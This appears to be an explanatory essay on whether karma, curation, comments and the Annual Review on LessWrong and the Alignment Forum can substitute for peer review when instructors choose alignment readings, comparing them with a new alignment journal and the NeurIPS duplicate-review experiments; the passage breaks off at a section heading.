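# Choosing alignment readings from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum: can karma, curation, comments and the annual review stand in for peer review?

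## What the two forums are and what their quality signals record

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are two linked websites where researchers and interested amateurs publish essays and debate them publicly. Both carry many posts on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want of them. Many of these posts are conceptual, meaning that they contribute an argument, a definition, a framework or a threat model (an account of how things might go wrong) rather than an experiment or a proof. Conceptual posts often never go through a journal or a conference, so an instructor who wants to assign one has no referees' verdict and must work from what the sites display: votes, moderators' selections, critical comments, and the result of a yearly vote on older posts.

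### Two sites on one database

LessWrong is the older forum and covers a much broader range of topics. Eliezer Yudkowsky started it in 2009, after three years of writing about bias and reasoning on a group blog, Overcoming Bias, and filled it with a long series of daily essays. Its stated subject is human rationality. LessWrong's staff explain in the site's FAQ that it has so many AI posts because Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and his essays attracted many people who cared about both rationality and AI safety. By 2015 activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak, according to the entry on LessWrong at the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017 and became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021.

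The same team built the Alignment Forum, which replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a site that dated from about 2015. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry gives 10 July 2018 as the date of the beta launch and 29 October as the official launch. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* reports that by 2021 several hundred researchers had written roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments there.

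LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share code, a database and user accounts. Every Alignment Forum post or comment automatically appears on LessWrong, marked with an omega symbol. A LessWrong post appears on the Alignment Forum only if someone with permission promotes it. A promoted post has the same text on both sites but a different score on each.

So much conceptual work is on these forums partly because in 2017 there was hardly anywhere else to read it. According to a fundraising post that Lightcone Infrastructure published in December 2025, the field then depended on conversations with a few core researchers around MIRI and Paul Christiano, and outsiders who tried to learn it from public documents either failed or took more than 200 hours. By 2020, Lightcone says, many people could learn enough to get started by spending 20 to 30 hours with the best posts. Lightcone was asking for donations,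 so it had reason to present this history favourably, but it also quotes a less flattering assessment by Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who wrote in 2020 that the Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

The Forum's founders deliberately chose a forum over journals and conferences. They thought those might have been the best tools in the past, but that a forum would now serve better because authors can publish at once, readers can share work by link, and many people can rate its quality. They called this last feature "peer review", in quotation marks. They also call alignment pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet share settled methods or agree on what counts as a result.

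Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who used to assess grants to Lightcone, called LessWrong and the Alignment Forum "the main place on the public internet" for in-depth discussion of topics such as AI safety research agendas. A course that excluded them on principle would have to teach much of the subject from summaries.

Getting a post onto LessWrong is fairly easy, so being there is little evidence of a post's quality. Moderators look over every new post. They also screen new users at their first post or comment, and may reject what does not fit. This work became heavy in 2025, when Lightcone reports that the amount of new content more than tripled, much of it in breach of the site's policy on AI-written text. Moderators also sort the posts they accept, without checking the arguments. Frontpage posts, which visitors see by default, must be relevant to the site's main interests,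 not depend on recent events, and aim to explain rather than persuade. All other accepted posts stay personal blog posts.

### What peer review certifies and what a teacher needs

In peer review, experts chosen for their knowledge assess a work for an editor or programme committee that decides whether to publish it. Reviewers must read the work and are supposed to establish that it is correct, new and important. *An Alignment Journal* announces a journal for this field that follows the usual pattern, with editorial authority held by a board of respected alignment researchers. Forum voters are self-selected and can vote on a post after reading little or none of it.

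An instructor's criteria only partly overlap with a referee's. Correctness matters to both, and especially to the instructor, because students new to a subject are the readers least able to spot a broken step. Novelty hardly matters for teaching, since a clear, later restatement of an idea often teaches better than the original post. A post is significant to an instructor if it helps students understand what researchers in the field disagree about. The instructor also cares whether a beginner can follow the text and whether its claims have held up since it appeared, which a referee has little reason to consider.

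### Karma

The karma of a post or comment is its weighted upvotes minus its weighted downvotes. LessWrong's staff tell users to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. They ask users to vote on the individual post, not its author, and they forbid mass voting and voting from fake accounts.

Readers are asked to vote for what they want to see more of, and they don't have to check an argument before voting for it. They may want more of something because it is right, funny or brave, because it takes up a topic everyone else has neglected, or because it is wrong in an interesting way. A reader's vote adds the same number of points whatever the reason.

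Votes also differ in weight. A user's own karma is the sum of the karma on everything that user has written, and the higher it is, the more points the user's votes can carry. Each voter chooses between a normal vote, which takes one click, and a strong vote, which on a computer means holding the button down. The site's page on vote strength, by the user jimrandomh and others, has these values:

| Voter's own karma, from | Normal vote | Strong vote |
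|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A strong vote gains roughly one point each time the voter's karma doubles. A user with 500,000 karma has 500 times as much as a user with 1,000, but their strong vote counts less than three times as much. A normal vote is worth at most 2 points. Older descriptions give a maximum of 3, and a reader commented under the FAQ that it still linked to code with that figure, although the limit had been 2 since February 2020.

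Suppose a new post gets a strong upvote from a user with 25,000 karma, worth 10 points, and normal upvotes from four users with 1,000 karma each, worth 2 points apiece. Its score is 10 + (4 × 2) = 18, from five people. It would have the same score if two users with 25,000 and 5,000 karma each gave it a strong upvote (10 + 8), if 18 newcomers gave it normal upvotes, or if 28 newcomers gave it normal upvotes and 10 gave it normal downvotes.

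Hovering over a score shows the number of votes, which gives a rough way to tell these cases apart. Eighteen points from five votes is 3.6 points a vote, and normal votes never exceed 2, so at least one person voted strongly. Eighteen points from 38 votes is about half a point a vote. Every upvote is worth at least 1, so an average below 1 means that some people downvoted. Eighteen points from 18 votes is ambiguous, because it may come from newcomers' upvotes or from heavier upvotes partly offset by downvotes. The check takes a second and is always worth an instructor's time.

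A post with 18 karma would have been below average in November 2025, judging by Lightcone's figures. LessWrong published 748 posts that month. About 212 came from participants in Inkhaven, a residency whose members had to publish every day. Those posts averaged 50 karma and the others 27.8, which gives an overall average of about 34. This average may be a poor guide to scores from earlier years. LessWrong had almost twice as many visitors in 2025 as the year before, and a score that looks modest today may have been a good one when fewer people were there to vote.

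The staff weight votes so that people who have earned the community's respect and trust have more influence than new sign-ups. This is a sensible defence against a passing crowd. But a user's karma pools everything they have written on the site, and LessWrong takes posts on practically any topic, so 25,000 points may represent years of alignment research or years of popular essays on something else. The weight of a vote therefore reflects the voter's standing on the site rather than their standing in the field, which would be more useful to an instructor.

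### Alignment Forum karma and who gives it

Posts also have a second total, Alignment Forum karma, which is marked with an omega (Ω) and counts only votes by users entitled to vote on Alignment Forum content. When one of these users votes on a cross-posted item at LessWrong, both totals change. Anyone else's vote changes only the LessWrong total. LessWrong displays both totals, and the Alignment Forum displays only the omega one. This arrangement was still in place in November 2026, when the header of *Richard Ngo's Shortform* (2020), a running page of short notes by an alignment researcher, carried the Alignment Forum's label and a separate omega total of 3. Because omega votes also count towards the LessWrong total, high scores on both are not two independent endorsements.

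The AI Alignment Forum has a small electorate. Its staff put full membership at 50 to 100 people in 2021, and its About page still gave that figure and the same admission rules in November 2026. Members come from organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI and their circles of collaborators. The administrators are likely to offer membership only after several existing members have become excited about a person's work, so even someone who works on alignment for a living and does it very well may not get in.

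In the LessWrong thread *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a moderator explained that the team takes applications into account but does not promise a quick answer, and that it basically never invites anyone without a long record of contributions "that we think are good". In another thread, *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, one respondent described looking through a person's comments and asking "would I reliably promote content like this?" Membership therefore depends on existing members' opinion of a person's work, and the omega score measures the opinion of a group that selects its own members this way.

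Full members can post and comment without review, and they can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Everyone else can either publish on LessWrong and hope that a member or an administrator promotes the post, or submit it directly to the Forum, where it joins a review queue. In its notice to non-members, the AI Alignment Forum promises a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. The submitted post goes up on LessWrong while it awaits review, whatever the decision.

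That queue is the closest either site comes to editorial screening, but nobody asks a specialist to review the posts. The administrators watch how a post does on LessWrong, and if several Forum members are discussing it there, they count this in favour of admitting it. Anything a person would bring up at a research workshop or with a colleague in the lab is welcome, so a fair number of posts are bound to be unfinished thinking. The Forum's stated aim is to show researchers only material that interests them, even if that means leaving some of it out.

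Promotion is therefore useful evidence that an established researcher or an administrator thought other researchers should see the post. A post that never reached the Forum may have escaped notice, so an instructor should not hold its absence against the author. Members can publish their own posts there without anyone's approval, so the presence of a member's post is evidence of the author's reputation but little evidence of the post's quality.

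Researchers' interests also differ somewhat from the needs of a class. During the beta the team asked 34 early users how often they would like to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they see). New theoretical research scored highest, at 4.4, followed by new machine-learning research at 4.2 and informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions at 4.1. Attempts to explain or summarise earlier work, which a teacher would look for first, scored 3.7. Informal discussion of very basic questions about advanced AI scored 3.3.

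Thirty-four people in 2018 are weak evidence, but one reader's experience is consistent with it. The Forum's staff recommend four introductory sequences (series of linked posts), starting with *Embedded Agency* by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI. A newcomer who followed this advice exactly in late 2021 commented on the FAQ that the sequence, especially in its illustrated version, had been "a confusing introduction to alignment", though they came to appreciate it later. Another commenter complained that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Someone on the team agreed that the list needed updating, but it still had the same four sequences in November 2026.

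### Curation

LessWrong's moderators choose about three posts a week for the Curated list, picking those that seem to them "especially well-written, insightful, instructive, or otherwise important". Only Frontpage posts qualify. Each curated post gets a star beside its title and is emailed to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, more than half of whom typically open the message. Three a week would be about 13 of the 748 posts in November 2025, or under 2 percent.

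Of all the signals, curation most resembles an editor's choice. It is done by identifiable people, whom the site lists on its team page. Its criteria include "well-written" and "instructive", which are much closer to a teacher's concerns than the meaning of an upvote is. But a post can earn its star for its prose or its importance alone, and correctness is not among the criteria. The staff say that they would recruit moderators for excellent judgement and an understanding of LessWrong's culture and values. Those qualities would suit a good magazine editor, but they don't require expertise in alignment. A star is good evidence that somebody careful found the post worth a general reader's time, but an instructor needs other evidence that a technical argument is sound, such as one about how a trained system might come to deceive its developers.

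Curation probably also adds to a post's karma, because thousands of people open the email announcing it, which brings in new voters. Karma and curation therefore should not count as separate evidence of a post's quality.

### Comments, agreement votes and the Annual Review

The comment section is often the place to look for criticism of a post, since critics write there in public and the author can reply. LessWrong's staff ask commenters to explain rather than persuade, to give their own view rather than a group's, and to get curious about people they disagree with. The LessWrong copy of a post is the better one to consult, because comments from people who aren't Alignment Forum members appear on that forum only if someone promotes or accepts them. Even the LessWrong copy may be missing some comments, because authors with enough karma can delete comments on their own posts.

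Comments receive karma as posts do, and since 2022 they have also had a separate agreement score. Voters use it to record whether they agree with a comment, and these votes don't change the comment's karma. The FAQ entry, dated July 2022, still describes the feature as a bit of an experiment, but the site has kept it.

A comment's karma and agreement scores can be informative together. If a critical comment has 30 karma and an agreement score of −12, readers were glad to have the objection but on balance think it mistaken. If the same comment had an agreement score of +25, voters would largely have accepted the objection, and an instructor should read it before assigning the post, and perhaps assign it too. Posts have no agreement vote, so a reader who finds a post beautifully argued but false has to express both opinions in a single karma vote, and nobody can separate them in the total.

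LessWrong also holds an Annual Review, in which users nominate posts that are one to two years old, review them and vote on them. It is the only signal with a built-in delay, so it is the best suited to showing whether an argument has lasted.

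## The case that forum vetting already does the work of peer review

The people who run LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have called what happens there peer review since the Alignment Forum opened. The EA Forum's entry credits the October 2018 launch statement to Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, and colleagues, who expected a forum to allow "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" than a conference or journal. The Alignment Forum's FAQ equates peer review with "distributed rating of quality". On LessWrong's page about the Annual Review, last edited in January 2026, the staff call the Review "kind of like our site's peer review process".

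"Kind of like" is imprecise. The claim makes most sense if it means that votes, public criticism and a retrospective vote together do what people want peer review to do, which is to catch errors, pick out the work worth reading and make authors write more carefully. If that is right, an instructor can trust a well-received post about as much as a refereed article.

### The argument and what each step assumes

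The argument starts with the weighting of votes, which determines whose opinion counts most in a large group, much as an editor does by picking a few referees. This assumes that karma tracks the ability to judge an alignment argument, which Raemon, the username of a LessWrong team member, doubts. When he redesigned the weighting of votes in the Annual Review, he wanted long-standing users with good judgement to count for more, but not too much more, because karma is "still a pretty messy indicator" (Raemon, 2024, *The 2023 LessWrong Review*).

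Weighting helps only if competent people vote, and here the forums have an advantage. Few reviewers at established venues know alignment well. One commenter on Habryka's 2023 proposal complained that their reviews therefore tend to be poor and to dwell on distractions. Many of the people who do know the subject use LessWrong, and Habryka said that a lot of the voters in the Annual Review were active in alignment. This argument assumes that these people vote on the particular post and read it closely first, but the voters on a given post may include none of the site's experts.

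Criticism on the forums is also public and stays with the text, whereas journal readers usually never see the referees' reports. In the discussion under Raemon's *Please Critique Things for the Review!* (2020), one commenter gave three reasons why public reviews are better. Newcomers learn from them what standard of reasoning the community expects. Readers who can follow a paper but don't know enough to check it can rely on someone who does. And since nobody has time to check everything they cite, a flawed work can become widely cited when a few hours of public scrutiny would have exposed it. The commenter had begun to audit a possible example, *Eternity in Six Hours*, a paper tied to a much-cited argument about the value of humanity's future in space, which few people seemed to have checked systematically.

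Raemon found that reviews on LessWrong were also getting lost, because someone who followed a link to a post years later might not see the extensive critique beneath it. Since December 2024 the site has displayed reviews with at least 10 karma beside the winning posts, both on its list of the best posts and in the spotlights on its front page. One of the leading posts in the Review held that winter was about AI control, an approach that tries to keep AI systems safe even if they are working against their developers. Anyone skimming the list also sees a dissenting review of it by John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, and an instructor could assign the post and the review together. But this works only if critics write reviews and if the community that chose the winning posts also upvotes good objections to them.

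Forum vetting is also faster than peer review. Four months is a good turnaround at the existing peer-reviewed venues, according to the commenter who complained about those venues' reviewers, while a forum post can get its first objections within hours. Even the founders of the new alignment journal call online distribution "extremely rapid" in *An alignment journal features and policies* (2026), and they accept that a few papers get deep scrutiny that way, although they think most do not. Their journal opened for submissions in October 2026, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal*. Publishing before checking depends on corrections reaching the people who read the original, and someone who read a post in its first week may never see an objection posted in its fourth. For an instructor, speed matters most on topics so new that no refereed treatment exists.

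The last step is the Annual Review, which judges posts in hindsight, whereas referees judge a paper before anyone has had a chance to use it. When Raemon (2019) introduced the first Annual Review in *The LessWrong 2018 Review*, he was unsure about much of the design but confident that it should look at older posts. He wrote that new posts often feel exciting, and that a year later people can ask whether a post has become a helpful intellectual tool.

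This assumes that voters reread the posts, or at least remember them. One user said in 2020 that they had not voted because they had forgotten the details of most posts, and that any vote they cast would mostly reflect how much they currently agreed with the main points. It also assumes that something has happened in the meantime that could have shown the argument to be wrong. A year can be long enough to test a prediction about the next generation of AI models, but it may provide no test of an argument about systems that nobody has built.

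### Why accept-or-reject decisions suit unfinished work badly

Defenders of the forums can also argue that a journal-style verdict doesn't suit much of what appears there. Wentworth made this argument in February 2021, in a reply to *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (adamShimi, 2021). That post asked for suggestions for an unofficial project that adamShimi was starting with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, to review Alignment Forum posts in depth and learn how to do it well. Wentworth said that a lot of work on the forums is exploratory, with people feeling out concepts and looking for the right way to frame a problem. They need to be able to discuss such ideas before the details are right, so the community's standards have to tolerate gaps, and he thought the forums managed this pretty well.

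An editor may ask for revisions but must eventually accept or reject a submission. Suppose a post proposes a definition of deception by AI systems that works for two examples and fails on a third. Rejecting it means that researchers who might have repaired the definition never see it, while accepting it gives a broken definition a journal's approval. Neither decision suits a post whose author never claimed it was finished. An author who expects such a verdict also has a reason to keep the idea private until it is polished, which may never happen. In the same thread, Collman raised a related worry that review could favour research that is clear and simple to justify over research that might matter more.

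Raemon's plan for the book of the best posts of 2018 shows how a forum can avoid having to either accept a flawed post as it is or reject it. He thought a post that made important points along with some unjustified claims could go in, as long as the book also included a review pointing out the questionable statements. His example was Yudkowsky's essay on "local validity", the idea that each step of an argument should hold up whether or not one agrees with the conclusion. Many seminars already pair a reading with a critique of it.

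The second half of Wentworth's reply helps the forums' case less. He wrote that authors are sometimes confident of a claim and want people to try hard to refute it. He proposed letting them request a "come at me bro" review, and he wanted readers to treat posts that survived it as more solid. He put forward five of his own ideas, including the claim that any alignment scheme that relies on people to use an AI safely or ask it the right questions is either very limited or unsafe. He would accept "this frame is wrong" and "this seems true but not useful" as valid objections, so he was asking for more than a check of his proofs. Another researcher, Charlie Steiner, thought that none of his own posts belonged in such a review because basically all of them were speculative, but he asked for comments on one that had never received any feedback.

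Wentworth gives a good reason not to send all alignment writing through a journal, but much less reason to think that the forums already do a referee's work, since he was asking for a kind of review they did not have. adamShimi had noticed the same gap, observing that people tend to comment on posts close to their own research, which is quite different from the thorough review that a lucky author gets in an established field. And if readers deliberately go easy on unfinished ideas, a friendly reception is weak evidence that an idea is correct. An instructor can therefore assign an exploratory post as an open problem for students to work on. Before assigning a post that argues for a firm conclusion, the instructor needs some sign that a capable person has tried to refute it.

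### Rewards in place of a gate

Peer review also affects what people write, because authors know that a referee will read it. Raemon's 2019 account of the Annual Review starts with the poor incentives that LessWrong's writers had without it. Votes and comments, he wrote, push people towards "clickbaity and controversial" posts. Rigorous posts often get few comments, because there is less in them to criticise or because criticising them takes more expertise. Once a post leaves the front page, people tend to forget it.

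His remedy was to add rewards that come later. The first Review offered $2,000 in prizes for the top three to five posts and up to $2,000 for the best reviewers. It also promised a printed book, partly because a book is hard to correct, which gives authors a reason to tidy up their work beforehand. He preferred "escalating positive rewards, rather than strong initial filters", so almost anyone may publish, but each further level of recognition is harder to reach. He modelled this on science, where new ideas go into journals and the important and true ones end up in textbooks. He had also heard many complaints about academic peer review, including that it is thankless, uneven in quality and mixed up with politics.

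In 2019, curation was the highest level, and Raemon did not think it was very high. The moderators curated a post only if they thought it made a good point. If they had also required it to be extremely well written, rigorous and useful, they "would basically never be able to curate anything". Standards may have changed since then.

He also wanted to separate the popular posts that everyone agrees are true and important from those that only put forward an exciting hypothesis, which karma can't do. He planned to have people vote on which posts seemed useful and which seemed "epistemically sound". The second vote would have helped instructors a lot. But the ballot he described in 2024 has a single scale, on which a 1 means a post was good and a 9 means it was a crucial piece of intellectual progress.

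By then Raemon saw the list of best posts and the better incentives as only about half of the Review's purpose. He was most excited by a side effect, the two months people spend arguing about how ideas fit together and forming a bigger picture as a group. An instructor would use the list, but Raemon, who organises the Review, sees it partly as a way to get people arguing.

All of this depends on people writing criticism. In 2020 Raemon called the Review one of the main ways LessWrong ensures high standards, and said it works in proportion to the effort critics put in. At about that time, a count in the comments found that 32 people had written 82 reviews of 75 posts, 24 of them by authors reviewing their own posts. The team was pleasantly surprised to get so many. Raemon also agreed that reviewing is hard. A reviewer often can't point to a single false step and has to ask whether the whole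 worldview behind a post is reasonable. A commenter pointed out that if the community shares that worldview, a critic who rejects it will struggle to make a believable case.

### How far the LessWrong team goes

Habryka's proposal of January 2023 is more modest than the slogan about peer review. Many people had told him they wished alignment had more of a review process. He hesitated to set up anything "very official and central" because it is hard to agree on standards of quality in a pre-paradigmatic field, and because he lacked the time to maintain it. In the meantime, he suggested using the Annual Review as a "test bed and bandaid", and urged people who wanted more review to start with the alignment posts from 2021, 88 of which voters had nominated. He thought the ten leading posts deserved fairly in-depth reviews, since people would probably read most of them for years and might base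 new research on them.

If the existing process worked, it would not need a stopgap. Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris, two researchers Habryka had named among those he had talked to about review, replied that they were not optimistic about it. Another participant suggested splitting the work, with people checking the details soon after publication and judging the larger significance two years later. This person added that the detailed check sometimes happens even earlier, in a private document that circulates before the post appears. That would be real peer review, but an instructor can see signs of it only when an author thanks the people who read a draft. Authors may also choose readers who already think as they do. The commenter who had complained about existing venues expected this, because criticism from people with a different outlook is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to use.

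The team's most recent defence of the Review, RobertM's *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), is blunter. It describes the team's yearly argument over whether the Review is worth the time. RobertM counts himself among the sceptics but still supports the Review, because he thinks every serious field needs something that stops its members from admiring their own nonsense. Mathematicians have proofs, and many physicists have experiments that others can repeat. LessWrong, he argues, is "playing on hard mode" because most of its questions allow no such test. Even where people can run machine-learning experiments, it is unclear how much the results bear on whether and how AI will kill everyone. This is a good argument that the community needs the Review, but RobertM leaves open whether the Review is up to the job.

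Some of the people who replied doubted this. One thought the Review would very likely fail to expose bad ideas, because it is meant to find the best posts, not to refute popular ones. This commenter proposed an "anti-review" to find posts that readers had loved but that turned out to be false or hopelessly confused. Another answered that this information already exists, since anyone can check which high-karma posts did badly in the Review. An instructor can do this for any post old enough to have been through the Review. A third pointed to a perverse incentive. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first review of a bad post helps it get there.

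In the Review that ended in February 2026, 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted. RobertM wrote in *Voting results for the 2024 Review* that few of the reviews had influenced his vote.

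## The case for formal expert review, and how reliable such review is

The Annual Review relies on volunteers, who choose which posts to review and how closely to read them. At the new Alignment Journal, editors choose the reviewers. Its founders write that forums "lack sufficient depth, filtering, and legible certification". They use "legible" to mean that outsiders, such as funders and researchers in neighbouring fields, can tell which work is good. They also think that experts rarely review a forum post in depth unless it is among the most popular.

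If the founders are right, an instructor can infer little from a lack of criticism under a moderately popular post, because probably no expert has looked for mistakes. They are promoting a rival to the forums, and they give an impression rather than a count, but adamShimi made a similar complaint about forum comments.

The founders are almost as critical of existing peer review. They agree that established venues are slow and have too little alignment expertise, and they call the reviewing pool at machine-learning conferences "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated". They are defending a kind of formal review that hardly exists yet.

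### Reviewers whom an editor chooses and pays

Eight senior editors have the final say over what the journal publishes. For each paper, they usually recruit an action editor, who finds the reviewers and leads the discussion. Authors can suggest reviewers, but the editor normally invites at most one of them. The journal also lists submissions publicly so that researchers can nominate themselves, and it uses large language models (LLMs) to look for suitable reviewers the editor might not know. Self-nomination lets people who care about a topic join the discussion, as they do on the forums, but an editor first checks whether they know enough.

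Only some of the people who run the Alignment Journal are forum regulars. According to the journal's announcement of its boards, the senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate with profiles on both forums, and Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor who works on reinforcement learning. Paul Christiano is an adviser. A mixed board makes it easier to find reviewers who don't share the forums' outlook, though editors still have to choose them and persuade them to take part.

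The founders planned to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. One schedule they suggested would pay $100 plus $20 a page, double that amount for an excellent review, and add $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the public summary. For a 20-page paper, a reviewer would earn $100 + (20 × $20) + $100 = $600 for an ordinary review delivered a week early, and (2 × $500) + $200 + $300 = $1,500 for an excellent review delivered two weeks early with the summary.

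The founders consider about $3,000 a paper reasonable, given that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Payment should make it easier to ask busy experts to read long, obscure posts, which forum readers tend to skip. The founders also list several problems it could cause. Reviewers may quarrel with editors about what counts as excellent, or suspect that favourable reviews pay better. Most government researchers, including those at the UK's AI Security Institute, could not accept the money.

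The discussion between authors and reviewers is confidential, and reviewers stay anonymous while it lasts. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes their names by default. The founders think privacy makes people more honest, particularly junior researchers who might fear reprisals, and that public arguments make both sides more combative and defensive. On LessWrong, anyone who criticises a well-known author does so in front of that author's admirers. The founders admit that privacy could also let a reviewer unjustly block a good paper without being held accountable.

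Reviewers apply three main criteria:

- **Correctness.** The claims must be "worthy of belief". Proofs and arguments must hold up, and serious caveats must be prominent, for example in the abstract.
- **Insight.** The article must advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score is not enough.
- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, the article should be the most valuable thing they could read now.

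The first criterion is the one missing from karma and curation. The second suits teaching better than it sounds, since the journal does not require strict novelty and accepts good syntheses of earlier work. The third is about researchers, so a paper could easily meet it and still be useless to beginners.

### Reviewer abstracts and the ODYSSEY trial

Most journals reduce several experts' opinions to a decision on whether to publish. The Alignment Journal will also publish a reviewer abstract, now called a review summary, with each paper. In it, one of the reviewers briefly describes what the paper does, where it is weak and who would benefit from reading it.

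The founders tried the idea on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in a series on the mathematics of alignment. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing the abstract. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so reviewing a paper cost roughly $850, including the abstract.

They asked for 150 to 500 words and told reviewers to avoid an overall verdict. A reviewer who thought something was weak had to describe the weakness so that readers could judge for themselves. One published example, by Daniel Herrmann, covers a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory. The theory roughly holds that an agent should follow the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. Demski tries to define a fair decision problem, meaning one that penalises a way of making decisions only for the decisions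 it leads to. He then proves that, under certain conditions, an agent using the theory would not want to rewrite itself.

Herrmann explains this in two paragraphs and uses a third for warnings. He writes that the theorems depend on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. The framework also suits updateless theories better than their rivals, so it can't easily settle which kind is right. A good comment thread might contain the same points, but an instructor would have to find them and work out which commenters understood the subject.

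Authors can ask for changes to the abstract and withdraw the paper if they don't get them, which gives reviewers and editors a reason to tone down criticism. The founders had worried about conflict but saw very little, which could mean the abstracts were fair or just mild. The published examples are fairly frank. One anonymous reviewer calls a result about random neural networks "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one.

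The trial is weak evidence about the effect of payment. When the founders described it, they had not paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme. The first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference, and the founders could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of the conference deadline. They also had no unpaid group for comparison. The trial does show that reviewers will write summaries of this kind for a modest fee.

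### What the journal leaves unreviewed

On 22 October 2026, the day MacKinlay and colleagues announced that submissions were open, the Alignment Journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three.

Three of the four prove formal results, about panels of AI reviewers, imperfect training targets and the knowledge that capable agents must have of their surroundings. The fourth, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, covers more than 20 proposed ways of controlling superintelligent AI, concentrating on their limitations. It could well suit a course, but an instructor choosing readings at the end of 2026 can't count on the journal to provide any.

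It will also never cover most of what the forums publish. Authors have to submit their own work, so a 2019 post whose author has moved on will probably stay unreviewed, even if teachers assign it often. The paper must also be available under the author's name on one of five standard preprint servers, such as arXiv or PhilPapers, unless the appropriate server doesn't take that type of paper. Someone who has written only a forum post would have to turn it into a paper first, and students might then be better off reading the paper.

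The editors also reject some kinds of writing without review, including surveys that lack deep synthesis and essays that set out a research agenda or a position without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. For now, the journal is unlikely to review work on the ethics, governance or social effects of AI.

Conceptual work is welcome if it contains an argument "precise enough to be wrong". A post arguing that a certain way of training AI will produce deceptive systems under stated conditions might qualify. A post that explains why its author expects disaster, or gives a useful name to a vague worry, probably would not. Courses assign posts of the second kind because students need to know what people in the field believe and why, and instructors will still have only the forum's signals to judge them by.

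### Two committees judging the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. The results are the best evidence of how much an instructor would gain if a referee had approved a post.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first experiment when they chaired the 2014 conference. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers into two committees, which judged those papers independently. The conference accepted one of these papers if either committee wanted it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the results.

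*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They duplicated a random tenth of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and its own area chair, the person who oversees the reviews and recommends a decision. The committees did not know about the experiment, but authors did because they had to answer two sets of reviews.

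| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither, including withdrawn papers | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The random figure is the disagreement rate expected if each committee chose its accepted papers at random. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7 percent of papers on average, so the chance that exactly one of the two would accept a given paper is 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 percent. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but their rate was closer to the random figure than to zero.

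The disagreement rate of 23 percent is low mainly because most papers are rejected, and two committees can easily agree to reject a paper. It also counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Leaving those out raises the rate to 203 in 764, or 27 percent. The last row of the table is more useful to someone reading a published paper, because it shows that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by different reviewers.

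Acceptance is still informative. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49 percent chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15 percent for a paper that the first rejected. A similar signal would be useful for a forum post, although a careful instructor would still want to check the argument.

Honours were much less informative. The two committees picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for talks or "spotlights", the conference's marks of distinction, and only three papers were on both lists. Those choices also depend on how many people a paper is likely to interest. An instructor choosing between two accepted papers should therefore give little weight to whether one of them had a spotlight.

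Some of the disagreement is harmless. The organisers showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews for the 203 papers on which the two had split, and got responses about 99 of them. Respondents called the paper borderline in 48 percent of cases, stood by the original decision in 45 percent, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7 percent. People who had put more effort into their reviews may have been more likely to respond, so these figures may make the committees look better than they were.

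In other, more worrying cases, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the organisers considered their flaws fatal. Without the experiment, such a paper could have gone into the proceedings if it had been assigned to the more lenient committee. Three or four expert reviewers catch some errors that readers would miss, but they don't catch everything.

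In the 2021 experiment, some authors wrote careful replies only to the committee that already liked their paper, which probably made the committees disagree more than they otherwise would have. Still, the result was very close to that of 2014, even though the conference had grown more than fivefold in between.

### What reviewers' scores contain and what they predict

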